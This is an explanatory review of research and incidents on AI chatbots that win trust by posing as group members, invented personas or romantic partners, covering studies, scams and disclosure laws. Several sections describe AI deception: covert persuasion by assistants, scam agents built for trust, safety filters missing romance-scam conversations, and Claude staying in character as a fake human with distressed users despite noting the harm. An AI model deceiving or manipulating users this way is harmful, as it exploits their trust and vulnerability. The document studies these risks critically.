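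An AI system can sound like a member of a group without claiming to be one. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. The researchers told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican and write short messages on vaccine mandates, election rigging and the deportation of immigrants. Some participants read these messages, while others read messages written by GPT-4 without a role or by professional political consultants. A control group read nothing. The researchers then asked participants for their views on each issue.

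Overall, writing in the language of the reader's own party made little difference. When the message supported a statement, own-party language moved readers 1.7 points further on a 100-point scale than the other party's language did, and 1.2 points further than GPT-4 writing without a role. When the message opposed a statement, own-party language moved readers 0.6 points further than the other party's language, but 1.3 points less than GPT-4 writing without a role. All four differences could easily be due to chance.

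Two of the individual messages produced clearer results. The message arguing that US elections are rigged was 4.3 points more persuasive in the language of the reader's own party than in the other party's. For the message opposing vaccine mandates, the difference was 3.7 points, but GPT-4 did just as well without a role, so the difference came from the other party's language being less persuasive. On rigged elections, the language of the reader's own party was 2.6 points more persuasive than GPT-4 without a role, a difference too small to be convincing given how many comparisons the researchers made.

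This was a weak test of affinity, because participants identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46 percent of the time. Readers who can't tell a writer's party have little reason to trust the writer as a fellow member. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to name its party or mention liberals or conservatives, because earlier studies had found such cues persuasive. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what partisans believe, or reduced each party to an off-putting stereotype. The experiment tested only three texts for each combination of role, issue and position, so a few clumsy messages could have affected the results.

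Without a role, GPT-4 was 3.0 points more persuasive than the consultants when supporting a statement and 2.4 points more persuasive when opposing one. Its advantage was mainly on right-leaning messages, which the consultants may have written less well because all eight were Democrats.

### Naming the chatbot's party

Two later experiments told participants directly about a chatbot's politics. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports one of them, in which a warning about political bias made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison had 2,144 Americans each talk with ChatGPT about one of their own beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had three turns to argue for the economists' view, and the researchers measured agreement with the original belief on a scale from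 0 to 4.

Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. A second group also read about political donations or statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that made him seem to favor that party. This group also saw a photograph of him with one of the party's leading politicians. A third group read only that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a party, and a control group read nothing.

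Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, by 0.93 after the shorter party warning and by 0.86 after the longer one. The 28 percent figure is for the longer warning. That warning also lowered the share of people who abandoned the belief entirely, from 34 to 22 percent. The general warning about bias had almost no effect. Participants evidently reacted to the suggestion that ChatGPT favored their opponents, not simply to doubts about its accuracy.

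People who read the longer warning wrote more to ChatGPT than the control group did, and argued with it more. They also rated it as less persuasive, which in this experiment matched the drop in measured persuasion. ChatGPT still kept more than 70 percent of its influence over them, even though they had just read that it was biased against their party.

None of the participants read that ChatGPT favored their own party, so the experiment can't show whether an AI system gains influence by seeming to belong to the user's side.

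In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. They randomly varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's party or the other party, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant about the issue.

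Participants who argued with a chatbot presented as a member of their own party felt less warmly toward that party and thought its members' views were further from their own. This shift in perceived views was still detectable at least four weeks later. Neither the chatbot's party label nor its position noticeably changed how strongly participants held their own opinions, and a same-party chatbot that disagreed with them had no more effect on those opinions than one that agreed.

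When an ally disagreed with them, these participants mostly doubted that the group shared their opinion, rather than doubting the opinion itself. A speaker who uses shared membership to argue against the group's beliefs may therefore weaken the bond they rely on.

The experiment could easily have missed a small increase in influence from the in-party label, because participants chose issues that mattered to them, talked for at most four exchanges and changed their opinions little in any condition. The chatbot also discussed only one subject, so the experiment did not test whether trust transfers from one subject to another.

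### Tailoring an argument and claiming membership

Using personal data to choose an argument is different from pretending to belong to someone's group. A chatbot trying to persuade a farmer to support a carbon tax could tailor its argument by explaining that the proposal includes a rebate for rural households, or it could claim to be a farmer who supports the tax.

A chatbot might try to persuade a farmer to support a tax by mentioning a rebate or by claiming to be a farmer too. The farmer can check whether the rebate exists and decide whether it is large enough. A real rebate is a reason to support the tax no matter who mentions it. By claiming to be a farmer, the chatbot encourages the farmer to rely on its judgment, but the farmer loses that reason to rely on it after learning that it has no farm. Tailoring an argument to farmers can still mislead them, for example if the chatbot mentions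 the rebate and leaves out a rise in fuel prices. The fault is then in the argument, and the farmer has some chance of finding it.

Evidence on how much tailoring helps in politics is mixed. Jaidka and Ahmed describe a randomized trial by Salvi and colleagues in which people changed their opinions more after debating a personalized language model than after debating another person. The model's advantage shrank when it had no personal information. On r/ChangeMyView, personal data added only about a point, possibly because the posters had already explained their opinions. Even generic replies could address each poster's reasoning, so guessing the person's age or ethnicity may have added little.

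The benefit of targeting may also depend on the issue. In earlier research by Tappin and colleagues, messages about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, changed opinions whether or not the researchers had targeted them to the audience, but messages about an immigration policy clearly changed opinions only when they had.

The largest experiments suggest that information persuades people more than personalization does. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarizes a study in *Science* by Hackenburg and others, in which almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed more than 700 political issues with chatbots. Telling the models to fill their arguments with facts and training them specifically to persuade increased persuasion the most. Personalization was not a main source of influence. The most persuasive model moved people who disagreed with it by 25 percentage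 points.

But the more persuasive a model was, the less accurate its claims were. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pushed to supply more facts eventually runs out of true ones and makes some up. Influence gained with made-up facts is undue, but it doesn't depend on affinity.

### Hidden persuasion with 2026 models

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested newer models in conditions closer to everyday use. The study concealed that its chatbots were meant to persuade but, unlike the Reddit experiment, did not present them as human or as members of a group.

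The researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a general-purpose assistant running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the normal assistant throughout and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

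The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The subject rarely came up, which explains part of the difference. Four in ten participants in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention of a basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances to raise it. Among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. The hidden arguments were usually brief remarks in conversations about something else, which gave the assistant less opportunity to make a case.

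Participants moved by 0.060 standard deviations if they had trusted the assistant before the hidden persuasion began, and by 0.021 if they had not. The difference is consistent with trust increasing influence, but it could easily be due to chance.

The hidden arguments also made people slightly more likely to consider the assistant biased and less willing to continue using it, although they trusted it as much as the control group did. These reactions harm the assistant's operator more than they would harm the operator of an account posing as a forum member, who can abandon the account and open another.

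Such an account can also search for discussions of its topic and join them instead of waiting for the topic to come up, which removes the main obstacle Velez and colleagues' assistant faced. The bots on r/ChangeMyView had another advantage, because every poster had asked for opposing arguments. Their success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often they would persuade people on an ordinary forum, where most members haven't asked for opposing arguments.

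## Chatbots presented with a race, dialect or religion

The bots on r/ChangeMyView posed as humans when they claimed to be Black or to counsel trauma victims. A company can also give a chatbot an ethnic identity while openly presenting it as AI. Meta did this with Liv, a character whose profile read "Proud Black queer momma of 2".

### Liv's changing family

In January 2025 Karen Attiah, a Black columnist at the Washington Post, questioned Liv and posted screenshots of its replies. She described the exchange in NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'*. Liv's first replies described an African American father from Georgia and a mother with Polish and Irish roots. When Attiah asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, it mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and "my mom's collard greens and fried chicken", although it had just described the mother as white. Meanwhile,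 other users were posting conversations in which Liv described itself as coming from an Italian American family or having Ethiopian and Italian roots.

Attiah also asked Liv who had built it. Ma (2025), in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, quotes the reply, which listed "10 white men, 1 white woman, and 1 Asian male". This reply is not evidence about Liv's makers, because a language model writes a plausible continuation of the conversation, and a confession is plausible after a series of pointed questions about race. Nothing suggests that Liv had access to Meta's staff records, and Attiah told NPR that she did not take its statements at face value.

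A second Meta character, "Grandpa Brian", shows how unreliable such confessions are. Its profile described a retired Black entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938. The chatbot first told the CNN journalist Allison Morrow that its identity combined a real man named Brian with 99 other people, and later that its biography was entirely fictional. It then compared its grandfatherly affection to the tactics of cult leaders. That comparison shows only what the model would write when a journalist pressed it.

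Liv's changing family history calls for the same caution. Liv told Attiah it had a Black father, but told a white friend of hers that it came from an Italian American family. The system may have guessed each user's race and matched it, or Liv's instructions may have left out its parents and the model invented new ones in each conversation. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask Liv the same question many times from accounts that suggested different ethnicities, and compare how often each background came up. Even a clear match would not show that anyone at Meta intended it, since a model can pick up on a user's background without instructions to do so.

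Liv's profile went blank while Attiah was still talking to it. A Meta spokeswoman told CNN that the accounts were part of an early experiment and that Meta was removing them to fix a bug that prevented people from blocking them. This explanation did not address the complaint about Liv's identity. Days earlier, a Meta vice president had told the Financial Times that the company was introducing AI characters with biographies and profile pictures. Meta later described the interview as a vision for the future rather than a product announcement.

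### AI monks, rabbis and priests

AI characters dressed as clergy have attracted large audiences. Anis (2026), in *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI*, a Religion News Service story published in America Magazine, describes Yang Mun, an AI-generated elderly monk in a saffron robe who has more than 2.5 million Instagram followers. His operators use his accounts to sell books and a guided healing program. Saahera Ashraf, a 32-year-old in Toronto, had saved several of his posts, believing he was a real teacher. Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, looked through his page and found a video recommending coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for back and hip pain, but found nothing telling followers that he was artificial.

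The comments suggest some followers value him. Columbia News Service's *Millions found comfort in a Buddhist monk but he was never real* (2026) describes users thanking him for making them "feel much better" and asking him for guidance. But thanks and follower counts don't measure how many people bought the program or tried the drink, and some followers may know he isn't real.

It is also unclear whether this is affinity-based trust. Someone who has never been to a temple can still believe that monks are wise and honest, and Mirghafori objected that Yang Mun borrowed that reputation. Rabbi Goldman, an AI-generated Orthodox rabbi with more than 1.5 million followers, is a clearer example of a character that appeals to outsiders. In his videos, he promised to explain why Jews are rich and directed viewers to a $9 guide called "How to Make and Invest Money Like the Jews". A guide with that title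 is aimed at non-Jews, who would value a rabbi for his supposed inside knowledge. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and engineer, called the character "a deep fake for antisemitism". Meta removed the account from its platforms.

The chatbot Father Justin was closer to a fellow member of the faith. Catholic Answers, a website about Catholicism, introduced it in April 2024 as an animated AI priest that answered questions. In at least one conversation, a user who may have been testing the chatbot made a confession, and it replied with what sounded like absolution, the forgiveness of sins that only a priest can give. Catholic Answers said it had not anticipated such requests, and dropped the title "Father" after criticism.

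### Cloned pastors

Other scammers impersonate real clergy. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Impersonate U.S. Pastors to Scam Churchgoers* (2026) describes scammers using deepfakes, AI-generated videos that imitate real people, to ask American churchgoers for donations. One of the clergy impersonated was Father Mike Schmitz, a Catholic priest with more than a million YouTube subscribers, who warned his audience, according to VICE's *Deepfake AI Pastors Are Scamming Churchgoers*. Miami Herald's *The newest church scam* reports a similar warning from a pastor in Fort Lauderdale. Bryce Allison, chief technology officer of the American Bible Society, says in Giatti's *AI has an 'impersonation problem', American Bible Society warns* that "the fakes don't even have to be good to work".

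Impersonating a known person differs from claiming to belong to a group. A fake video of Schmitz persuades viewers because of what they already think of him, and would work on an admirer who had nothing in common with him. It resembles Bishop Eddie Long vouching for Ephren Taylor in front of his congregation, except that Taylor needed Long's cooperation and a scammer with a convincing clone doesn't need the pastor's. The experiments on similarity therefore provide little evidence about how well AI clones of pastors work.

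The two deceptions also require different checks. A churchgoer who doubts a video can call the church, and the real pastor has good reason to deny making it. Allison advises ministries to work out in advance how their members would know that a message is genuine. If a monk is invented, followers have nobody to call, and no real person has a reason to complain. They would have to ask where he trained and which temple he belongs to, and few people who watch a one-minute video about forgiveness will do that.

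Some accounts disclose their use of AI only in their profiles. ASIS International's *Scammers AI vs Churches* describes Guided in Grace, a TikTok account with over 10,000 followers that posts viral sermons by pastors who are probably fictional. Its profile mentions using AI "to show a parallel universe", but its video captions don't mention AI.

### An experiment with dialect and slang

None of these incidents shows whether a group identity made anyone more willing to follow a chatbot's advice. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested one sign of identity, the way a chatbot speaks. They recruited 498 Black Americans who spoke African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who used queer slang.

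Each participant watched two short videos full of easily missed details, then was asked questions such as what color watch a woman was wearing. An AI agent offered help with each question, in standard English for one video and in the participant's own dialect or slang for the other. Participants could use the agent's response or answer on their own. The researchers counted how often they chose the agent, a measure of behavior rather than opinion. The agent's answers were hidden, so participants could base their choice only on the wording of the offer.

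GPT-4 produced the dialect versions. For queer slang, the researchers had it imitate celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul. They kept only phrases that at least four of five reviewers recognized as the intended dialect or slang.

Basoah and colleagues expected people to rely more on the agent that spoke like them. The table gives the results, with the size of each difference in standard deviations.

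| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher for standard English (0.12) | No clear difference (0.08) |
| Trust | Higher for standard English (0.19) | No clear difference (0.03) |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard English (0.20) | No clear difference (0.07) |
| Frustration | Lower for standard English (0.21) | Lower for standard English (0.25) |
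| Sense of connection with the agent | No clear difference (0.05) | Higher for queer slang (0.23) |

Speakers of African American English put less trust in the agent that used their dialect and accepted its help slightly less often. Queer slang speakers felt more connected to the agent that used their slang, but did not trust it or rely on it more. According to the abstract, both groups relied more on the agent that used standard English. Among queer slang speakers, however, the difference could be due to chance.

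The effects are small, and the comparisons included only the roughly 400 people in each group who recognized the dialect or slang. They would have left out anyone who found the phrasing pleasantly familiar without identifying it, and an assistant that slowly picks up a user's turns of phrase may work through that kind of familiarity. The agents also made single offers rather than holding conversations. Participants never saw an answer, so the experiment can't show whether a familiar dialect makes people accept wrong answers.

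### Personas built around the user's worries

People responded more favorably to a chatbot with an invented life story. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that asks what is worrying the user and then creates five fictional people who have had the same worry. The user picks one, and the chatbot plays that person. For a computer science student anxious about finding work, it might become a 26-year-old graduate who struggled to break into AI research.

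The researchers recruited 210 Americans to talk about their careers and randomly divided them into three groups. One group talked to the matched persona, one to an ordinary chatbot, and one to a chatbot that made brief personal remarks unrelated to the user's situation. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. After removing people who failed an attention check or strayed from the topic, they analyzed ratings from the remaining 170.

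Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they felt a bond with the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.26 for the matched persona, 3.25 for the chatbot that made generic remarks about itself and 2.89 for the ordinary one. The matched persona had a larger lead when participants rated whether the chatbot was relevant to them, averaging 5.75 compared with 4.24 and 4.19. Generic remarks therefore raised the ratings only a little, while claiming to have had the user's own problem raised them considerably more.

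Participants in the persona group chose their character from five options, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that having a choice may have raised the ratings. Sharing a worry about a promotion is also a weaker form of shared identity than belonging to the same church, and the study did not test ethnicity or religion.

The researchers report that users revealed something personal 62 percent of the time right after the persona had shared an invented confidence, compared with 25 percent after its other messages. Over the whole conversation, however, users' disclosures were shallowest with the persona, averaging 0.78 on a depth scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.90 with the ordinary chatbot and 1.11 with the one that made generic remarks. The persona may have affected when people confided in it without getting them to confide more.

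Oh and colleagues did not measure whether anyone took the chatbot's advice, but the advice contained a kind of false evidence. In one published reply, the persona says it made itself more visible to senior managers and "successfully secured a promotion". The promotion never happened, yet a reader could reasonably treat a colleague's success as a reason to try the same thing. The researchers warn that in areas such as mental health, feigned experience could "induce undue trust" and discourage people from seeking professional help.

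One reason to take that warning seriously is that community health workers in India were less critical of a chatbot presented as a colleague. Like Oh and colleagues' personas, that chatbot claimed experience relevant to the questions, whereas a listener can't judge from an agent's use of African American English whether it can remember the color of a watch.

### Why group cues can backfire

Participants' comments in Basoah and colleagues' experiment suggest several reasons why people may reject a chatbot that sounds like them. One is that the chatbot may come across as a stereotype. A model learns how a group speaks from text by and about its members, and may reproduce the group's most noticeable features instead of the way any one person talks. Some Black participants felt that the agent mocked Black culture, a reaction similar to Attiah's to the fried chicken. Hackenburg and colleagues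 raised the possibility that GPT-4 also relied on stereotypes when it imitated Democrats and Republicans.

People may also notice that a speaker is imitating them and wonder what the speaker wants. "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly," one participant wrote. Several participants also thought slang was out of place in a factual task. Some Black participants associated standard English with intelligence and described the African American English agent's speech as improper. Basoah and colleagues connect this to a wider social prejudice, so the lower trust in that agent may partly reflect the dialect's low status rather than a dislike of imitation.

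The remaining reason is that a machine has not lived the life its speech implies, and listeners who know the speaker is software may resent the pretense. One participant disliked the idea of AI using African American English, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Basoah and colleagues argue that the agent's claim to an identity it could not have was a bigger problem than its seeming too human.

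These reasons may not hold for long, or for every chatbot. Basoah and colleagues used GPT-4, and newer models can probably imitate a dialect with fewer clichés. They would still have no past of their own, but participants in Oh and colleagues' study warmed to a chatbot's invented past even though they had picked it from a list. Followers who believe Yang Mun is a real monk have no reason to object that a machine cannot be a Buddhist. The poor results for dialect are therefore weak evidence that people will resist a chatbot's group identity when the imitation is good or when they don't know they are dealing with software.

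### The case for familiar language

A chatbot can speak in a familiar way without deceiving anyone, and one that always uses standard English is not neutral for speakers of African American English or queer slang. Basoah and colleagues cite research showing that language models have difficulty understanding and producing African American English, which puts its speakers at a disadvantage when they type as they talk. Some participants in their own study welcomed the agent that used this dialect. One found it easier to understand, and another said that its answers "felt more like me talking". Queer slang speakers were more enthusiastic, and about a third of the comments on their agent expressed positive emotions ("I enjoy being called diva!").

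The same holds for religion. Shaykh AI uses the approved teachings of Nurjan Mirahmadi, a Sufi Muslim teacher in Vancouver, to answer questions. When a user asks who it is, it describes itself as a "compassionate Sufi guide" but adds that it is neither a human being nor a spiritual authority. Researchers at the University of Texas trained a system on more than 1,000 hours of lectures by Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York. It can direct users to the moment in a video where he made a particular point, so they can check its answers. Sarvapriyananda was impressed, though he told Anis that AI "can't actually transmit spirituality".

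This is a good argument for letting people choose how an assistant speaks to them, but not for giving the assistant an invented biography. A user can enjoy the slang or find the right scripture without believing that the assistant grew up in Harlem or took vows. Much of the benefit doesn't require imitation, because an assistant that understands African American English can answer in whichever style the user prefers.

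An assistant that is honest about what it is might still earn some unwarranted trust by using familiar language. In Basoah and colleagues' experiment, speakers of queer slang who felt more connected to the slang-using agent also tended to rely on it somewhat more (a correlation of 0.26). But the feeling of connection may not have caused the reliance, and the slang did not increase reliance on average.

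### What the law requires chatbots to disclose

As of December 2026, the main disclosure laws in the European Union, California and New York are meant to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI. None requires a company to disclose that a chatbot's ethnicity or faith is invented.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to design them so that users learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list deception, impersonation and manipulation among the risks the rules should reduce. According to TrustArc, the rule makes an exception where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The guidelines include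 bots on social networks among their examples of systems that must comply, according to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, so a character like Liv would need a notice in the EU today unless it was obviously AI.

The rule on chatbots does not cover Yang Mun's videos, because his followers watch them and don't converse with him. Providers of AI video tools must put a machine-readable mark in the output, but viewers may never see it. Whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A cloned Father Schmitz fits that definition, but an invented monk may not, because he resembles nobody in particular. The European Commission says that platforms which only distribute such material are not responsible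 for disclosing it, but encourages them to preserve the mark.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple conversations, but not bots used only for customer service, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must issue a clear notice that it is "artificially generated and not human", according to the statute's text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). Operators who know that a user is a minor must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and repeat the reminder every three hours, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

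New York's companion law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. This requirement applies whether or not anyone would be misled.

A company could satisfy all three laws and still run a character like Liv. Attiah knew throughout that she was talking to a language model, and Liv still described its Black father. A user who reads that a chatbot is not human can, in principle, work out that it has no race or religion. But Oh and colleagues' participants felt closer to a persona they had watched the software create, and in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, labeling a chatbot as AI hardly changed how far it moved people's opinions. Shaykh AI's statement that it has no spiritual authority goes further than any of the three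 laws requires.

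## Scams in which AI builds a relationship over days

A romance-baiting scam starts with a friendly message from a stranger. Weeks or months later, the victim sends money to a fake cryptocurrency platform. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers text dozens of people at a time. The victim comes to trust the scammer as a friend or partner, whether or not the two share an ethnicity or religion.

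In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied how much of this work AI could take over. They interviewed people who had worked in the compounds, then ran a week-long trial in which an AI agent and human texters tried to win the trust of the same volunteers.

### The three stages of the scam

The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level scam work, most of them as trafficking victims. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. The insiders described a process that the researchers divide into three stages: "hook", "line" and "sinker".

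In the hook stage, workers send texts that seem to have gone to the wrong number, or approach people through fake dating and social media profiles. They use the first few conversations to learn the target's age, job, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops anyone who has little money, replies rarely or keeps expressing doubts, and concentrates on people who seem lonely and eager to talk.

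In the line stage, workers build trust by sending personal messages every day, mirroring the target's interests and values, and sharing invented details about their own lives. They usually play someone attractive, wealthy and self-made. One trafficking survivor had posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry. The job suggested that she didn't need anyone's money, and most men didn't ask about it in detail.

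The mirroring extends to painful experiences. A scam playbook the researchers analyzed includes the line "I've felt that same pain before", which turns a target's confession into something the two have in common. Oh and colleagues' chatbot similarly claimed that it had once had the same career problem as the user.

Once the target trusts the worker, senior staff take over for the sinker stage. They introduce the fake investment platform and often let the victim withdraw some early profits, as in a Ponzi scheme. Then they press for larger sums, and invent fees or technical errors when the victim tries to take money out. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

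### How much of the work AI already does

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the hook and line stages. The other 13 percent handled the sinker stage, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues argue that AI could readily take over the work of the 87 percent because it consists of scripted text conversations. But the figure comes from a single division and does not measure how well AI would do the work.

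From late 2024, the researchers asked about AI in more detail. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said ChatGPT was part of their daily operations. Workers mainly used it to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies from the chat history. Some syndicates were testing whether one worker could use AI to keep several conversations going at once.

None of the insiders described an AI system that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than access to a model. The researchers expect this to change as prices fall and police raid more compounds.

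### A week with two texting partners

For the trial, the researchers recruited volunteers from the first author's university and its networks for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic.

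Both partners had similar invented backgrounds and followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks and victims' chats. They kept the conversations friendly rather than romantic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. Participants then rated each partner on several scales of trust and connection before learning that one partner was an AI.

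Participants trusted the AI more overall, and a difference at least this large would be unlikely if the type of partner made no difference (*p* = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, which covered whether participants felt they could confide in their partner (*p* = 0.004). They also rated the AI higher for reliability, meaning whether it would keep a promise, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.076). Reliability matters more than being able to confide in someone when deciding whether to hand over savings to them.

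Forty-six percent of participants installed an app at the AI's recommendation, compared with 18 percent at the human partner's. Installing an app is an action, so the installation rates are better evidence of influence than the trust ratings.

### Problems with the comparison

Only 22 people completed the trial. Ten others enrolled but withdrew, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest. Every remaining participant dealt with both partners, so the withdrawals can't have given one partner a more trusting group than the other. But the people who stayed may have enjoyed texting strangers more than most people do.

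Gressel and colleagues give no significance test for the difference in installations. The percentages correspond to about ten people for the AI and four for the human. Only participants who installed one partner's app and refused the other's show a preference, so the result could be fairly convincing or quite weak, depending on how many people installed both. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's and nobody installed only the human's. If the partner made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If nobody installed both, the split would be ten to four, and the probability would be about 0.18.

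The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, each with its own pretext. Some participants may simply have had more use for a productivity app.

The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training and took part as one of their normal work duties. Workers in the scam compounds have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The trial therefore shows that the AI did better than briefly trained amateurs, but not whether it would do better than the workers it might replace.

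Part of the AI's advantage may have come from the amount of contact. The researchers estimate that participants sent it nearly twice as many messages as they sent the human. Participants may have written more because they liked it more, or come to like it because it was always available. A syndicate would benefit either way, but if contact was the cause, a human who texted as much might do equally well.

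The researchers point out that their volunteers were probably more familiar with technology than typical victims, and so perhaps harder to deceive. But the volunteers also had good reason to trust both partners, because they met them through a university study. A request to install an app is less suspicious in a study than from a stranger who texted the wrong number.

Finally, both partners made the request only after a week of conversation. Some people might install a free app for anyone who asks politely, and unless we know how many, we can't say how much of the 46 percent was due to the relationship.

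### Why content filters missed the conversations

Companies that build chatbots can use automated filters to check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of the hook and line stages. Experts on these scams reviewed 40 percent of the conversations for realism.

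None of the three filters correctly identified any of the conversations as harmful. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 percent of them and the other two flagged 2 percent or less, but every flag was for the wrong reason. One filter classified a message as harassment because it contained the phrase "I'm rooting for your awkwardness".

Among other scams, Llama Guard flagged 97.6 percent of conversations in which someone posed as a tax official and 75.6 percent of those about fake overpayments. OpenAI's and Google's filters flagged no scams of any kind because they look mainly for abusive language. Llama Guard also covers crimes such as fraud, but a romance-baiting conversation contains nothing that resembles fraud until someone mentions money.

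The test was hard for the filters to pass because it left out the stage in which the scammer takes the money. A message asking whether someone slept well is harmless in itself, and a filter that blocked such messages would also block most conversations between friends. The filters checked one message at a time, so they could not have detected a suspicious pattern over several days.

### A network of dating apps with thousands of AI personas

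Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas that had talked with at least 25,000 people, mainly in the United States.

The personas produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most 94 per user, or nearly seven a day. That is enough for a regular exchange, but the same average could also come from a few intense relationships and many brief ones.

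About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They did things Claude could not, such as appearing live on video, which made the apps seem genuine.

The studio gave users a limited number of messages and matches and charged for more, so it profited from keeping conversations going. Unlike a romance-baiting scam, it never needed to persuade anyone to make a large investment. Lonely users could have lost a good deal of money in small payments, but Anthropic does not report how much they spent or estimate how many believed they were talking to a person. The studio's software did track users who had begun to suspect a bot.

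Claude had the same difficulty as the filters because its instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible within a conversation. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic examined, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

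OpenAI's February 2026 threat report covers similar misuse by accounts that used ChatGPT while posing as a dating agency, according to Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

### Trust from intimacy and trust from a group

An affinity fraudster exploits trust that already exists within a group. A romance scammer has to build trust with each victim separately, and nobody in the victim's community vouches for the scammer as Bishop Long did for Ephren Taylor.

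The trial suggests that attention can account for much of the trust people place in an AI. The agent posed as a social media consultant from Delhi with men and as a software engineer from Mumbai with women. It did not choose a nationality or religion to match each participant, and the participants came from 12 countries. When they explained why they liked the AI, they mentioned its interest in them. One reported feeling understood and called it "a very good listener". The agent may also have mirrored participants' opinions, and the trial can't separate the effects of agreement and attention.

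People can also feel close to a partner who confides in them, even one who pays no attention to what they say. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 German students exchanged answers to a series of questions with a partner of the same gender. The partner's answers came either from real people or from fictional students that an older Google model, PaLM 2, had invented. The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, so no partner could respond to anything a participant wrote.

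Participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles. When the questions were personal and participants believed their partner was human, closeness averaged 4.48 with the AI's answers and 3.85 with real people's. With small talk, participants felt closer to the real people, though that difference could be due to chance. The AI's answers to personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships than people's answers did, and participants tended to feel closer to partners who used more of these words (a correlation of 0.24).

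The answers came from only six fictional students and six real ones, so a few reserved people could have lowered the human average. The real students also had to answer truthfully and within about 90 seconds. Confiding in a stranger is risky for a real person, which is one reason to treat it as a sign of trust, but a fictional student risks nothing by revealing a painful memory.

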